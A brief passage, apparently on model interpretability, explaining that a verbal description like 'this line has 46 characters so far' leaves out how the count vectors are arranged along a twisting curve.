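A description in words also leaves out how the vectors are arranged. The description "this line has 46 characters so far" could be correct without showing that the vectors for different counts lie along a twisting curve.
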